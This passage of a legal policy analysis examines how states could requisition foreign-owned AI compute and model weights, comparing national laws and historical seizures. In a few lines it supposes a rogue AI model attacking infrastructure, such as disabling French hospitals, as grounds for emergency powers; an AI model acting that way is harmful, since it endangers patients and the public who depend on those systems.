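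These proposals follow a government-commissioned review. In *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, Slay (2026) concluded that the Act needs major change because it is too complex and slow to respond to new threats. She drew on 50 written submissions and a survey of 89 people, most of whom thought the Act was not equipped for emerging risks, including AI. There was broad support for extending the Act to AI services and the largest cloud providers, which would class many more AI data centres as critical infrastructure. However, the review focused mainly on preventing attacks and did not propose taking computing capacity.

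### France: requisition by decree

French ministers could take computing capacity much more directly. France's military programming law of August 2023 rewrote the Defence Code's rules on requisition, some of which dated from 1877. The government can now requisition people, companies, goods and services by decree in the Council of Ministers, which the President chairs.

The decree must respond to a current or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population, the country's territory or its institutions. A threat that triggers France's international defence commitments can also be enough. The test does not require a declared war, and because it covers foreseeable threats, a decree would be easier to justify in the kind of tense year that worried Britain's defence reviewers.

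France's power to requisition services is especially useful for compute. The government could order the US cloud company's French subsidiary to run the state's programs on 5,000 chips instead of seizing the servers. The company would keep its own software and administrators, and its other customers could stay on the remaining 15,000 chips. The requisition must be proportionate, and the state can use it only if no other adequate means is available in time. An offer to rent out the chips would therefore be the cloud company's best defence, as in Sweden.

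French law also has a more specific requisition power for a pandemic. Under the public health code, a prefect, the state's representative in a department, can requisition goods and services when an influx of patients or the health situation justifies it. The drafters had hospitals and medical staff in mind, but computing time is also a service. Ministers would probably want to decide the future of an international AI cluster themselves rather than leave it to a local prefect.

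An AI system that was disabling French hospitals would threaten activities essential to the nation, so ministers could also use the Defence Code to stop it, but they would still need someone who knew how to do so. The code has no equivalent of Australia's list of what officials may do to a computer.

The 2023 law also lets the state require suppliers to put certain defence orders ahead of other work. If the armed forces already had a contract for computing time, ministers might be able to use this power to have military work done before other customers' work, without requisitioning anything.

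### Germany: a 1950s law for things and services

Germany's Federal Requisitioning Act of 1956 (Bundesleistungsgesetz) allows the authorities to demand property and certain services for defence, to avert a threat to the existence or democratic order of the state, and to meet Germany's obligations to allied forces on its territory. As in Norway, the authorities could use the last of these purposes to take an American company's servers to support American troops.

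The act was written for an army that needed lorries, buildings and transport. It applies well enough to a data hall and its servers, but less clearly to running AI programs for a ministry, the service an inexperienced requisitioning authority would most want. The act also fits model weights poorly, because German civil law defines a "thing" as a physical object. A power over movable things would therefore cover the disk but not obviously the information on it.

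Requisition is a last resort, as it is in France and Sweden, so a defence ministry that had not tried to rent the computing capacity would have a weak case.

A separate 1965 law on securing the economy, the Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz, is better suited to sharing out scarce capacity. It lets the federal government regulate the production and supply of goods and services for civilians and the armed forces. However, its main powers depend on a state of defence, a formal "state of tension" or specific approval from the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Declaring a state of tension requires a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag. Ministers could therefore face a long political argument before they could order a cloud company to put the army's work first.

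Neither law would help much in an ordinary pandemic, because a shortage of computing time for vaccine research threatens neither Germany's defence nor the existence of the state. Nor would they help much against a rogue model unless its attacks were extremely serious. German ministers would then have to rely on health law, police powers or new legislation, since the trusteeships Germany has used to take control of foreign-owned companies rest on energy law.

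### The European Union: asking companies to change the queue

The EU adopted the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2747, in response to the shortages and border closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. The act has applied since May 2026 and covers sudden, exceptional crises that seriously disrupt the single market or its supply chains.

The Council, where the member states' governments vote, can activate an "emergency mode" for up to six months on a proposal from the European Commission, and can extend it. The Council can also list the goods and services that are essential for responding to the crisis. The Commission can then send a company a "priority-rated request", which asks it to put particular work ahead of its other orders.

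The company can refuse. If it accepts, its promise becomes binding and takes priority over its existing contracts, and the company can be fined for breaking it. Acceptance also protects the company from some claims by customers who have to wait, but only if their contracts are governed by the law of a member state. The US cloud company's contract with the laboratory is probably governed by American law, so accepting could leave it open to claims from the laboratory, its largest customer.

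The Council could in principle put computing capacity on its list, since the list can include services. The case for doing so would be strongest if a failure at one large cloud provider cut off hospitals and payment systems in several countries. But the rules on priority requests were written mainly for goods, such as equipment that a factory could produce faster, and a request for three months of computing time would not fit them easily.

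The EU's 2024 regulation excludes semiconductors, so it could not support a request for more chips. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 has crisis rules for semiconductors, including priority orders, but they are aimed at chip factories in Europe and would not give a ministry access to chips already in use in a data centre. The 2024 regulation also leaves national security and defence to the member states, so a French or German armed force that wanted computing power would use national law.

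In June 2026 the Commission proposed a law specifically on computing capacity, the Cloud and AI Development Act. Standal and Storesund explain in *Data centers*, an article for the law firm Schjødt, that it responds to the EU's limited data-centre capacity and its dependence on a few foreign providers. Member states would set up zones where data-centre permits take no more than 12 months, and would adopt national strategies for investing in AI computing. The article covers only selected parts of the proposal, but the measures it describes are meant to build capacity, and none are crisis powers.

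The proposal could still matter in an emergency, because governments that help pay for new AI data centres can negotiate priority access in the funding contracts. Such a contract would be far easier to enforce than a requisition order against an unwilling American company, but it would not cover machines that companies had built without public money.

### The same site under four systems

The laws described here differ widely on whether a ministry could obtain 5,000 of the site's chips for three months, or whether ministers could stop the laboratory's model.

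| | Using 5,000 chips for three months | Stopping the model |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Only as a response to a serious incident affecting critical infrastructure | Yes, if it is causing such an incident; ASD can do the work if the companies will not |
| France | Yes, by decree, if a serious threat justifies it | Yes, on the same test, but with less detailed powers inside the system |
| Germany | Yes, for defence or a threat to the state; more clearly for the machines than for a running service | Only if the model threatens the state or its defence |
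| European Union | The Commission could ask, if the Council had listed computing services; the company could refuse | No |

France has the best law for a ministry that needs computing time, because the state can demand a working service even in peacetime. For stopping a dangerous model, Australia's law is the best, and it is the only one of the four that names an agency with the technical staff to do it. A government writing new legislation could combine them by creating a power to order computing services, letting a technical agency step in if the operator refused, and setting a separate test for each power.

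The American companies would face different risks in each country. In Germany the cloud company might lose its machines for months, whereas in France it could keep control of them but have to turn away paying customers. In Australia the interruption might be shorter, but the laboratory would risk a foreign intelligence agency copying its data. Australia's close intelligence ties with the United States might reassure the US government about that risk, but they would be less reassuring to the laboratory, because its most valuable asset is its model weights, which can be copied.

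## What have governments seized from foreign owners, and what followed?

No government is known to have requisitioned an AI data centre from a foreign owner. The closest evidence comes from governments that hurriedly took other things from foreign owners, including battleships, face masks and a steelworks. The table lists six such cases, and a seventh in which the US government threatened an American AI company.

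| Year | Who acted | Whose property | What the government took or controlled | The owner's country at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Britain | Ottoman government | Two battleships in British shipyards | Neutral, and soon an enemy |
| 1917 | United States | Norwegian shipowners | Fifteen shipbuilding contracts | Friendly neutral |
| 2020 | France | Mölnlycke, a medical supplier | Face masks in a warehouse | EU partner (Sweden) |
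| 2022 | Germany | Gazprom | A gas company: first control, then ownership | Adversary (Russia) |
| 2025–26 | United Kingdom | Jingye | A steelmaker: first direction, then ownership | Rival (China) |
| 2025 | Netherlands | Wingtech | A veto over decisions at a chipmaker | Rival (China) |
| 2026 | United States | Anthropic | Nothing, because officials only made a threat | The United States itself |

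### Two Ottoman battleships, 1914

On 31 July 1914, four days before Britain entered the First World War, Winston Churchill, who ran the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, moved to seize two battleships that British yards were building for the Ottoman Empire. He consulted few people first. The ships were the *Reşadiye*, at Barrow, and the larger *Sultan Osman*, on the Tyne. The Admiralty presumably relied on the royal prerogative, because Parliament did not pass the Defence of the Realm Act, the main source of wartime powers, until 8 August.

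*‘Our Dear Reşadiye’* (Conlin, 2021) shows that British, French and German banks lent the money for the smaller ship, along with Vickers, the company building it. Ottoman newspapers and a patriotic navy league had persuaded the public that donations from ordinary families had bought it outright. The price was £1.8 million, which interest raised to £2.9 million, and the Ottomans had paid only 36 per cent of that total when Churchill took the ship. British lenders therefore had money in property that their own government seized, much as Norway's export credit agency has money in the Narvik data centre.

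The Ottoman government prepared a publicity campaign in the United States, where its ambassador planned a film about the seizure that would tour theatres for six months. To make amends, Churchill offered on 19 August to deliver the ships when the war ended and to pay £1,000 a day until then (Churchill Archives Centre, 1914). Payments would start once all the German sailors from two warships sent to Turkey had left the country, and would continue while Turkey remained neutral. A telegram from the day before, also in the Churchill Archives Centre, describes the war minister, Enver Pasha, as receptive to compensation.

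But the Ottomans had signed a secret alliance with Germany on 2 August and entered the war on its side that autumn. Many Turks later believed that the seizure had driven their country into the war. It is probably not the full explanation, because the treaty was signed only two days after the seizure and must already have been under discussion. Ottoman politicians who wanted the alliance could, however, use the seizure as a strong argument for it.

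Turkey never got its money back for the battleships, and it gave up any claim to repayment in the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, reproduced in the Qatar Digital Library's *Treaty of Peace with Turkey* (1923). Philip Snowden, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told MPs in 1924 that Turkey had held claims over the ships, but that its declaration of war had prevented Britain from assessing those claims and had transferred them to the British government (Hansard (1924)). The MP who questioned him put Turkey's payments at about £5 million, which looks too high, since on Conlin's figures Turkey had paid only about £1 million for the *Reşadiye*. The same MP said that the Ottoman government, while still neutral, had retaliated by seizing the property of British residents, who were still waiting for compensation ten years later. Snowden did not accept that the reprisals had come before the war.

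Churchill also took warships that British yards were building for Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Greece and Norway. None of those countries went to war with Britain over it.

### Norwegian ships that did not exist yet, 1917

Norwegian shipowners began ordering from American yards in July 1915, when the war was making ships scarce and expensive. The United States joined the war in April 1917 and wanted every ship it could get. On 15 June Congress gave the President power to requisition ships, shipyards and shipbuilding contracts. The government had to pay "just compensation", and an owner who thought the President's figure too low would receive 75 per cent of it and could sue for more.

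On 3 August the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a government company, sent an order to almost every US shipyard requisitioning all large cargo and passenger ships under construction, a total of 437 steel vessels. It told the yards to finish the ships as fast as possible, accept no more money from the original buyers and transfer the finished ships to the US government.

Norway had expected this, and its minister in Washington had already agreed with the State Department that both sides would leave matters as they were until a mission led by the explorer Fridtjof Nansen could negotiate. The Norwegians offered to let the United States use the ships until about six months after the war if they could keep ownership. The vice-chairman of the US Shipping Board proposed a similar plan on 4 October, but no other member would second it. Two days later the chairman told Nansen that the board would keep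 the ships, and by December he was describing them as "completely and permanently taken over".

The United States and Norway sent fifteen claims to arbitration at The Hague. The United States offered $2.68 million, arguing that it had taken only physical things, namely the unfinished ships and their materials. Norway asked for $13.2 million before interest, or about $18 million with it.

*Norwegian Shipowners' Claims* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 1922) is the most useful precedent for compute because the arbitrators rejected the American argument that the United States had taken only physical things. The US Emergency Fleet Corporation's letter to the shipyards had listed contracts, plans and payments among the things it was requisitioning. The corporation had also told the yards to build to the old contracts, paid the remaining instalments itself and kept the benefit of almost $2.5 million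 that the Norwegians had already paid. The arbitrators concluded that it had put itself in the buyers' place and so had taken the contracts as well as the steel. A contract to have a ship built was property under the US constitution and international law, so the United States had to pay for it.

This mattered a great deal in three of the claims, where the yard had never laid the ships' keels, so there was hardly anything physical to value. The United States had offered $22,260 for each contract, and the tribunal awarded $205,000.

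The arbitrators accepted that the United States could take the contracts while the war lasted. But they found no sufficient reason for keeping the ships after the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919, when the Fleet Corporation was already returning ships to other owners. They awarded what they considered fair market value. They refused to reimburse everything the Norwegians had spent, since some had bought their contracts at speculative prices after the requisition, and they refused compound interest. The award totaled $11,995,000, more than four times the American offer.

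At the hypothetical site, this reasoning would help the US laboratory, which only rents the chips, as well as the cloud company. If the host state requisitioned the servers and took over the rest of the laboratory's rental term, the laboratory could argue that the state had taken something with its own market value, especially if a shortage had raised the price of computing time since the laboratory signed. Microsoft could make the same argument at Narvik, where its contracts run to billions of dollars. The argument would be weaker if the state took only the machines and left the laboratory free to sue the cloud company for breach of contract, because the Fleet Corporation had taken over the Norwegians' contracts and used them.

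The tribunal also blamed American officials for failing to make a proper inventory. In 1919 a Fleet Corporation engineer could not establish how complete one ship had been when the government took it. The arbitrators said compensation should include items the owners could have proved if officials had made a valuation at the time. A ministry taking over a data centre would be wise to record on the first day which machines worked, who was using them and at what price.

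The losing side never accepted the award's reasoning, which weakens the award as a precedent. The American arbitrator refused to attend when the tribunal announced it. In the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to President Harding*, Charles Evans Hughes called the award confused and poorly reasoned. He thought the United States had been entitled to keep the property as long as it wished, provided it paid, and that the arbitrators had no right to decide when the emergency had ended.

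Hughes still advised the President to pay. He doubted that another tribunal would overturn the award, and he saw a greater danger in giving Norway the chance to raise a treaty clause that the two governments had agreed to keep out of the first arbitration. The clause dated from 1783 and protected the ships and goods of each country's citizens from seizure by the other "on account of any military expedition, or any public or private purpose whatever". The United States would then have struggled to play down the clause, because it had relied on a similar one when Spain seized American property in Cuba, and had insisted that even an offer of compensation did not make such a seizure lawful.

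The US government paid in early 1923 but announced that it would not treat the award as a binding precedent (The Press, *A Decision Questioned*, 1923). It objected that the arbitrators had given foreign owners better protection than American ones. The Norwegian government replied that a later tribunal would decide for itself whether the award was a precedent, whatever the parties to the original case thought (*The Norwegian Chargé (Steen) to the Secretary of State*). If Norway took an American company's servers, the company's lawyers would therefore want to cite Norway's own winning award, even though the US government had refused to treat it as binding.

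### Swedish masks in France, 2020

The pandemic led to a dispute between France and Sweden, two EU members with no prior quarrel. On 3 March 2020, the French government requisitioned by decree the stocks of protective masks held by manufacturers and distributors. Mölnlycke, a Swedish medical supplier, kept its stock for southern and western Europe at a distribution centre in Lyon. The decree therefore covered several million of its masks, many of which it had promised to customers in Italy, Spain and other countries.

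Mölnlycke objected publicly, and Swedish ministers pressed the French government to release the masks. In early April, about a month after the decree, France allowed part of the stock to leave for Italy and Spain. The Swedish government thanked France and did not retaliate.

Of these cases, this one most closely resembles a friendly host state running short of computing time in a pandemic. France acted because the goods were on its territory, and it did not single out the Swedish company. A data centre in one country can also serve hospitals in several others, so a requisition there might interrupt vaccine research in an allied state with less compute. A ministry that had wiped a laboratory's servers and installed its own software could not return the capacity as easily as France could release masks once the pressure grew.

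### Gazprom's German company, 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German government feared for its gas supply. Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of Russia's state-controlled gas company Gazprom, owned important storage sites and gas traders in Germany. Around the start of April 2022, Gazprom tried to transfer the subsidiary to an obscure new owner, which ordered its liquidation.

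On 4 April the economy ministry put the company under a trusteeship. The national energy regulator took over the owner's voting rights and could replace managers and give them instructions, while the owner formally kept its shares. The ministry based the first order on foreign-trade law. In June it extended the trusteeship under an energy-security act that parliament had recently amended at its request.

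Russia responded in May by banning dealings with the company and its subsidiaries, which stopped gas deliveries to them. The company had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices, and the German state lent it billions of euros to do so. Germany nationalised the company in November 2022.

A trusteeship of this kind would appeal to a government that wanted compute because it leaves the staff, contracts and licences in place and changes only who gives the managers their orders. It would work best where a local subsidiary itself ran the servers. At the hypothetical site, the administrators answer to a parent company in the United States, so even if a trustee controlled the local subsidiary's votes, the subsidiary's managers might be unable to log in to the servers.

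### British Steel, 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, planned to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. A furnace that goes cold is very difficult to restart, so ministers had little time. Parliament sat on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day.

The Act let ministers direct how the company used its plant and let officials step in if the company disobeyed. The furnaces stayed lit. British Steel remained privately owned, as AJ Bell's *Legislation to nationalise steel in UK clears House of Lords* notes, but the government directed it and helped pay its bills for the next fifteen months.

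Ministers ended that arrangement with a second law, announced as a bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. It let them take a steel company into public ownership if this met a public interest test. Electronic Specifier's *What does the King’s 2026 speech mean for UK industry?* (2026) lists national security, support for the economy and critical national infrastructure among the test's grounds. The bill became law in mid-July, allowing ministers to transfer either a company's shares or its property (AJ Bell's *British Steel could be nationalised within days; royal assent granted* (2026)). They nationalised British Steel on 16 July.

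In June, before the bill passed, Jingye said it had begun consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China, and complained that it had received no reasonable compensation, according to Argus Media. Three days after the nationalisation, it called the government's action an "unlawful expropriation" and said it would seek full compensation through international arbitration (Eurometal's *Jingye vows legal action, seeks “full recovery” after UK nationalizes British Steel* (2026)).

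China's government cautiously supported British Steel's Chinese owner. Its commerce ministry accused Britain of taking the company "forcibly" (Reuters' *China disapproves of British Steel nationalisation decision by UK*, 2026). The next day, its foreign ministry said it would watch how Britain handled the matter and take appropriate measures "if warranted" (Reuters' *China says it will take measures on UK's nationalisation of British Steel*).

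The compensation dispute will center on what British Steel was worth. The law provides for an independent assessment, according to the UK government's *Bill that could nationalise British Steel takes first step through Parliament*. Reuters describes the company as loss-making, which would tend to lower the figure, but Jingye (2026) says it rescued the business from near insolvency in 2020 and returned it to profit within a year. The owner of 20,000 working AI chips would be in a stronger position because it could cite the rental price it had been charging.

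For a data centre, the 2025 Act is a more useful model than the nationalisation, because it gave ministers control without changing the owner. But ministers wanted the existing workforce at Scunthorpe to keep doing its existing job, whereas a government commandeering compute would want the site to do something new.

### The Dutch order over Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, concluded that Nexperia's chief executive was putting the company's Dutch and European operations at risk. According to the law firm CMS, the government feared that knowledge and production capacity would move to China. There was no shortage yet, but the minister was trying to prevent one.

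The Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which lets ministers give orders to companies to keep goods available in an emergency. Nobody had invoked it before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The order of 30 September barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year. The minister could also block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe, while ordinary production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

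On the scale of control used here, the Dutch order was a direction, though news reports often said the state had seized the company. The state took no chips or shares and did not run the factories.

A court did more to remove the owner from control. In October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes about how companies are run, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, appointed a temporary director and placed the shares under independent management. Other members of Nexperia's board had brought the case. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), officials insisted that they had no part in the court's decisions. The court case and the government's use of the Act are separate procedures under Dutch law, but they came within days of each other and had a combined effect on Wingtech.

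China retaliated by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese affiliates and subcontractors. Nexperia relied on them to assemble and test its products, so the ban soon left carmakers around the world short of chips, which the order had been intended to keep available. On 19 November, after talks with the Chinese government, Karremans suspended the order, seven weeks into its planned year.

Wingtech did not regain control after the suspension, because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber upheld those measures and ordered an investigation, finding valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, including in its handling of a conflict of interest (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). Wingtech expressed "strong dissatisfaction" and said the court had failed to restore its legitimate rights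 as a shareholder (Global Times' *Wingtech expresses strong dissatisfaction with Amsterdam Enterprise Chamber’s latest ruling*, 2026).

Of all the foreign-owned assets in these cases, Nexperia was the most like an AI data centre, because it depended partly on operations in its owner's home country, where Dutch orders had no force. The United States could do to a host state roughly what China did to the Netherlands, by stopping software updates, remote administration or deliveries of replacement chips.

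### The threat to Anthropic, 2026

The only case involving one of the most advanced AI models concerns a home state and its own company. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had refused to let the US military use Claude to make final targeting decisions without human involvement or for mass surveillance inside the United States, though the military was already using the model for other work. DW quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that, to the company's knowledge, these two exceptions had not held back the armed forces' use of its models.

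On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until that Friday to drop the restrictions. Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut ties with it, or invoke the Defense Production Act. That law, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered the armed forces and the second that they needed its product.

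Reports differ on what the Pentagon meant to demand under the Act. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon would have forced Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes a threat to use the existing software without the company's agreement.

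The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the threat was lawful depends on what the government is demanding, and that the statute is ambiguous in ways that could help either side. An order for a product Anthropic already sold would look fairly ordinary, but an order to retrain the model to behave differently would require the company's engineers to make something new.

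Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had not passed the Act as a tool "to extort American companies". She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would destroy the bipartisan agreement that keeps it in force (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

The US government had advantages that a host state would lack, because Anthropic's managers, engineers and headquarters were all within American jurisdiction. Home states generally find their own companies easier to command, as Britain did when it requisitioned merchant ships for the Falklands war in 1982. Even so, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic cooperate rather than take the model and run it without the company.

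### How far the cases apply to compute

In three of the cases, control that began as temporary or uncertain ended in permanent ownership. The first American order in 1917 did not disclose whether the government intended to keep the ships permanently. The German trusteeship was to last six months, and the first British Steel act did not change the company's ownership. An American cloud company that received a three-month requisition order could reasonably doubt that it would get its assets back after three months.

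The exceptions are the French masks and the Dutch order, from which governments retreated within weeks. France needed the goodwill of its partner Sweden during the pandemic, and China controlled a stage of production that Nexperia could not replace. Norway in 1917 and Jingye in 2026 had little to withhold, so they asked for money. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a host state should give less weight to its legal powers than to what the owner's side could cut off. The United States could cut off many things, including military help, chips and software.

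Several of the cases are poor guides because the owner came from a rival country. German, British and Dutch ministers could present the owner as part of the problem, since it was abandoning a gas company, closing furnaces or moving technology abroad. Voters and allied governments mostly accepted this. At the hypothetical site, the American companies would have done nothing wrong, and the host state would be acting against the country it relied on most for defence. The Norwegian and Swedish cases are closer politically, but one involved private shipowners from a small neutral state and the other a product that cost very little to make.

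The seized property was also simpler to use than AI servers would be. Vickers had supplied everything on the *Reşadiye*, so the Admiralty had the builders, the drawings and the spare parts at Barrow. The American yards had the Norwegians' plans, and Scunthorpe had its steelworkers. The Ottoman navy could not disable a battleship from Istanbul, but a laboratory in California might be able to lock its model in Norway within minutes. A model can also be copied, unlike a battleship. A laboratory that lost its servers would still have its model at home, and a state that obtained a usable copy could keep it after returning every machine.

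AI chips would also become outdated faster than ships. Churchill could offer to return a battleship after the war because it would still be usable, though older. The Norwegian shipowners waited five years for their award. If a state took that long to return or pay for AI chips, they would be several generations out of date, and the laboratory would have missed the period in which it needed them.

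## Could a government that seized a data centre take and use the model weights?

Ministers in Britain or Norway could probably lawfully order a copy of the US laboratory's model weights. They would have much more trouble getting a usable copy, because the laboratory encrypts the files at the hypothetical site and keeps the keys in the United States. For most purposes, a ministry would do better to run a freely available model on the seized chips.

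An order for "the model" could mean any of three things.

| What the state demands | What it gets | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| The disk | A physical object with an encrypted file on it | The cloud company loses a disk; the laboratory still has other copies |
| A readable copy of the file | The weights themselves | The laboratory loses their secrecy |
| The right to run the model | Permission, perhaps for a limited time or purpose | The laboratory loses some control over who uses its model |

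A government that requisitioned everything in a data centre would have the disk holding the model weights, but it would not have a readable copy of the weights or permission to use one. A ministry can also use a model without any of these, as ordinary customers do, by sending questions over a network and getting answers back while the weights stay with the laboratory.

### Why English law does not treat information as property

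In the 1970s a civil engineering student at Liverpool University got hold of an exam paper before the exam, read it and put it back, never having meant to keep it. Prosecutors charged him with stealing the questions as intangible property. A magistrate dismissed the case, and in *Oxford v Moss* (1978) the High Court agreed. The paper was property but the questions were not, according to a newspaper report, Papers Past's *Exam. 'preview' not criminal* (1978). The law firm Macfarlanes' *Stop thief confidential information theft and the protection of trade secret* still considers the case good authority.

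The state can requisition a disk that holds model weights, but the weights themselves are information, like the contents of the exam paper in *Oxford v Moss*. Under that decision, nobody can steal information in the ordinary legal sense, and a power over "property" might not cover it.

The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). Your Response managed a database for a publisher, Datateam, and after a dispute over fees it refused to give Datateam access until it paid. Your Response claimed a lien, the right that allows a repairer, for example, to keep a car until the customer pays the bill. The court held that a lien was not available because nobody can possess an electronic database (Inner Temple Library, *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd*, 2014). A company could have practical control over the information, but this was different from physical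 control of an object (Mondaq).

Lord Justice Moore-Bick nevertheless said Your Response had broken its contract by refusing to give the publisher a copy of the database, Pinsent Masons reported. A court can therefore enforce a duty to hand over a file without deciding that the file is property, which would help a government that wanted model weights.

### What the 2025 Act changes

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property, which is everything except land. Things in possession are objects someone can hold, and things in action are rights enforceable in court, such as debts. The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* provides that something can be the object of property rights even if it is neither, and expressly includes digital things. The Act came into force on 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland has its own property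 law, so the Act would not apply to a data centre there.

The Act removes one argument against treating weights as property but leaves the most important one, that pure information cannot be property. Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister who took the bill through the Lords, explained that this is because people can copy information exactly without affecting the original. Someone who emails a Word document still has it, whereas someone who transfers a crypto token does not. He said courts would apply the usual tests to each kind of digital asset, and that digital photos are not personal property (Parallel Parliament's *All 6 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*). Judges can use such statements by ministers to interpret an unclear Act.

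The Law Commission, the official body that proposed the Act, was more definite. It thought pure information would never qualify and that digital files were unlikely to in most cases, according to Pinsent Masons' *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions*. One of its tests is whether a thing is "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of it necessarily interferes with another's. Weights fail this test, because the laboratory and a ministry could run the same model at the same time. The other test is whether the thing exists and can be used independently of any legal claim to it. Weights seem more likely to pass this one, since an unauthorised copy runs as well as an authorised one, but the Commission thought information failed both tests. It reworded its draft after some readers wondered whether it would turn pure information into property, according to the law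 firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

Michels and Millard take the opposing view in *The New Things* (2022). They agree that information is not property but argue that a digital file is a distinct virtual object, created by a computer's software, that the law could recognise as property. New Zealand's Supreme Court moved in this direction in *Dixon v R* (2015), a criminal case in which it treated security-camera files as property. Critics reply that a "file" is only a convenient metaphor for information stored on a device.

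An English court could use the 2025 Act to follow New Zealand, but the minister's statements and the Commission's report make this unlikely for weights. The government and the laboratory might also change their positions during the case. Ministers would want weights to count as property when they requisitioned them, but perhaps not when the laboratory asked for payment, and the laboratory would want the reverse.

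Winning the argument over property might not help ministers much. For the new kind of property, the Law Commission prefers control to possession. A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets what's new* explains that control means being able to use a thing and to let others use it or stop them. On that test, a laboratory in California that held the only keys would still control its weights, even if British soldiers guarded the disks.

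### Could ministers order someone to hand over a copy?

British ministers could avoid the question of whether weights are property. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act can provide for requisition, but they can also require a company to carry out a task. Ministers could therefore require the laboratory to deliver a readable copy of its weights.

The courts are used to granting access to information without deciding who owns it. In *Fairstar v Adkins* (2013), a company wanted to see business emails held by its former chief executive. The Court of Appeal let the company inspect them because of the duties he had owed it. According to SCL's *Information is Still Not Property*, the court side-stepped the question of ownership.

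An order for the weights alone could give the ministry little more than several terabytes of numbers. To be useful, the order would also have to cover the software that loads and runs the weights, the files that convert text into a form the model can process, and the settings the laboratory uses. It would have to name a version, since laboratories update their models often.

The order should also specify when the ministry must delete its copy. A deletion duty in the regulations would lapse with them after 30 days at most, even if the ministry still had the copy. Ministers would therefore need to set a deletion date within that period, or agree one with the laboratory in a contract.

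Proportionality would be the laboratory's best defence. If it offered to run the model for the health service, ministers would struggle to explain why they needed a permanent copy of the laboratory's most valuable asset. They would have a better case if the laboratory refused all service, or if the armed forces needed to use the model on a secret network with no outside connection. Their strongest case might be an AI emergency, because investigators may need to examine the model that caused the harm and might not trust the laboratory's own tests.

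Enforcement depends on who receives the order. The US cloud company could hand over the encrypted copy but could not decrypt it. The laboratory could decrypt it, but the courts may not apply British law to a key in California. In a 2021 case brought by the American engineering company KBR, the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its statutory powers to make a foreign company with no business in Britain produce documents it held abroad. Emergency regulations could partly meet that objection by stating expressly that they applied abroad, but a British court would still have no practical way to make the laboratory obey. If the laboratory had a London office, ministers could serve the order there, but its London staff might not have access to the key.

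In Britain, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 also lets officials who have lawfully obtained encrypted material require anyone who has the key to disclose it or provide a readable version. They normally need a judge's permission. The maximum sentence for refusing is two years in prison, or five in a national security case, compared with three months under emergency regulations. That threat might persuade an engineer in London who could reach the key, but a local technician who has never had it could not comply.

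### Norway's word "rights"

Under section 25 of its Civil Protection Act, Norway can requisition "rights and movable property of any kind". This wording is broad, but "rights" may not cover model weights. The Act's list of terms does not define the word, which in law ordinarily means a claim or permission that the law recognises. A licence to use the laboratory's model would fit that meaning much better than the weights themselves, which are a file of numbers.

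The phrase "movable property of any kind" may not cover model weights. Section 25 mentions electrical power separately, which suggests that its drafters did not expect the phrase to cover everything without a physical form. The Act also lets the ministry order an owner to make "the thing" available at a particular place (Lovdata), which suits a lorry or a server better than a file that can be stored in Narvik and San Francisco at the same time.

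Section 25 would therefore give Norway the disk and perhaps the right to run the model, but it is a doubtful basis for demanding a readable copy. A rule made under the emergency preparedness act of 1950 would be a stronger basis, provided that war or a comparable danger allowed ministers to use the act. Norway would then face much the same problem as Britain, because the person able to comply would be in the United States.

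A government could still benefit from taking over a customer's right to use the model. If a Norwegian bank had bought a year's access from the laboratory, for example, the ministry could requisition that contract and use the model through the bank's account, as long as the laboratory kept providing the service. Buying its own account would be cheaper for the ministry, unless the laboratory had no capacity left to sell.

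### European licences and data requests

Two EU laws look as if they might help a member state obtain model weights. The first is the 2025 regulation on compulsory licensing for crisis management. Once the EU has activated a crisis mechanism, the European Commission can license a company to use another company's invention without the owner's consent, in return for payment, but only as a last resort.

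The regulation covers patents and closely related rights, but not copyright or secret files. A vaccine manufacturer with a licence can at least start from the patent's public description of how the invention works. Laboratories keep their weights secret and seldom rely on patents to protect them. A licence might let a ministry use a patented technique in a laboratory's software, but it would not give the ministry the weights, because the regulation does not oblige owners to reveal trade secrets.

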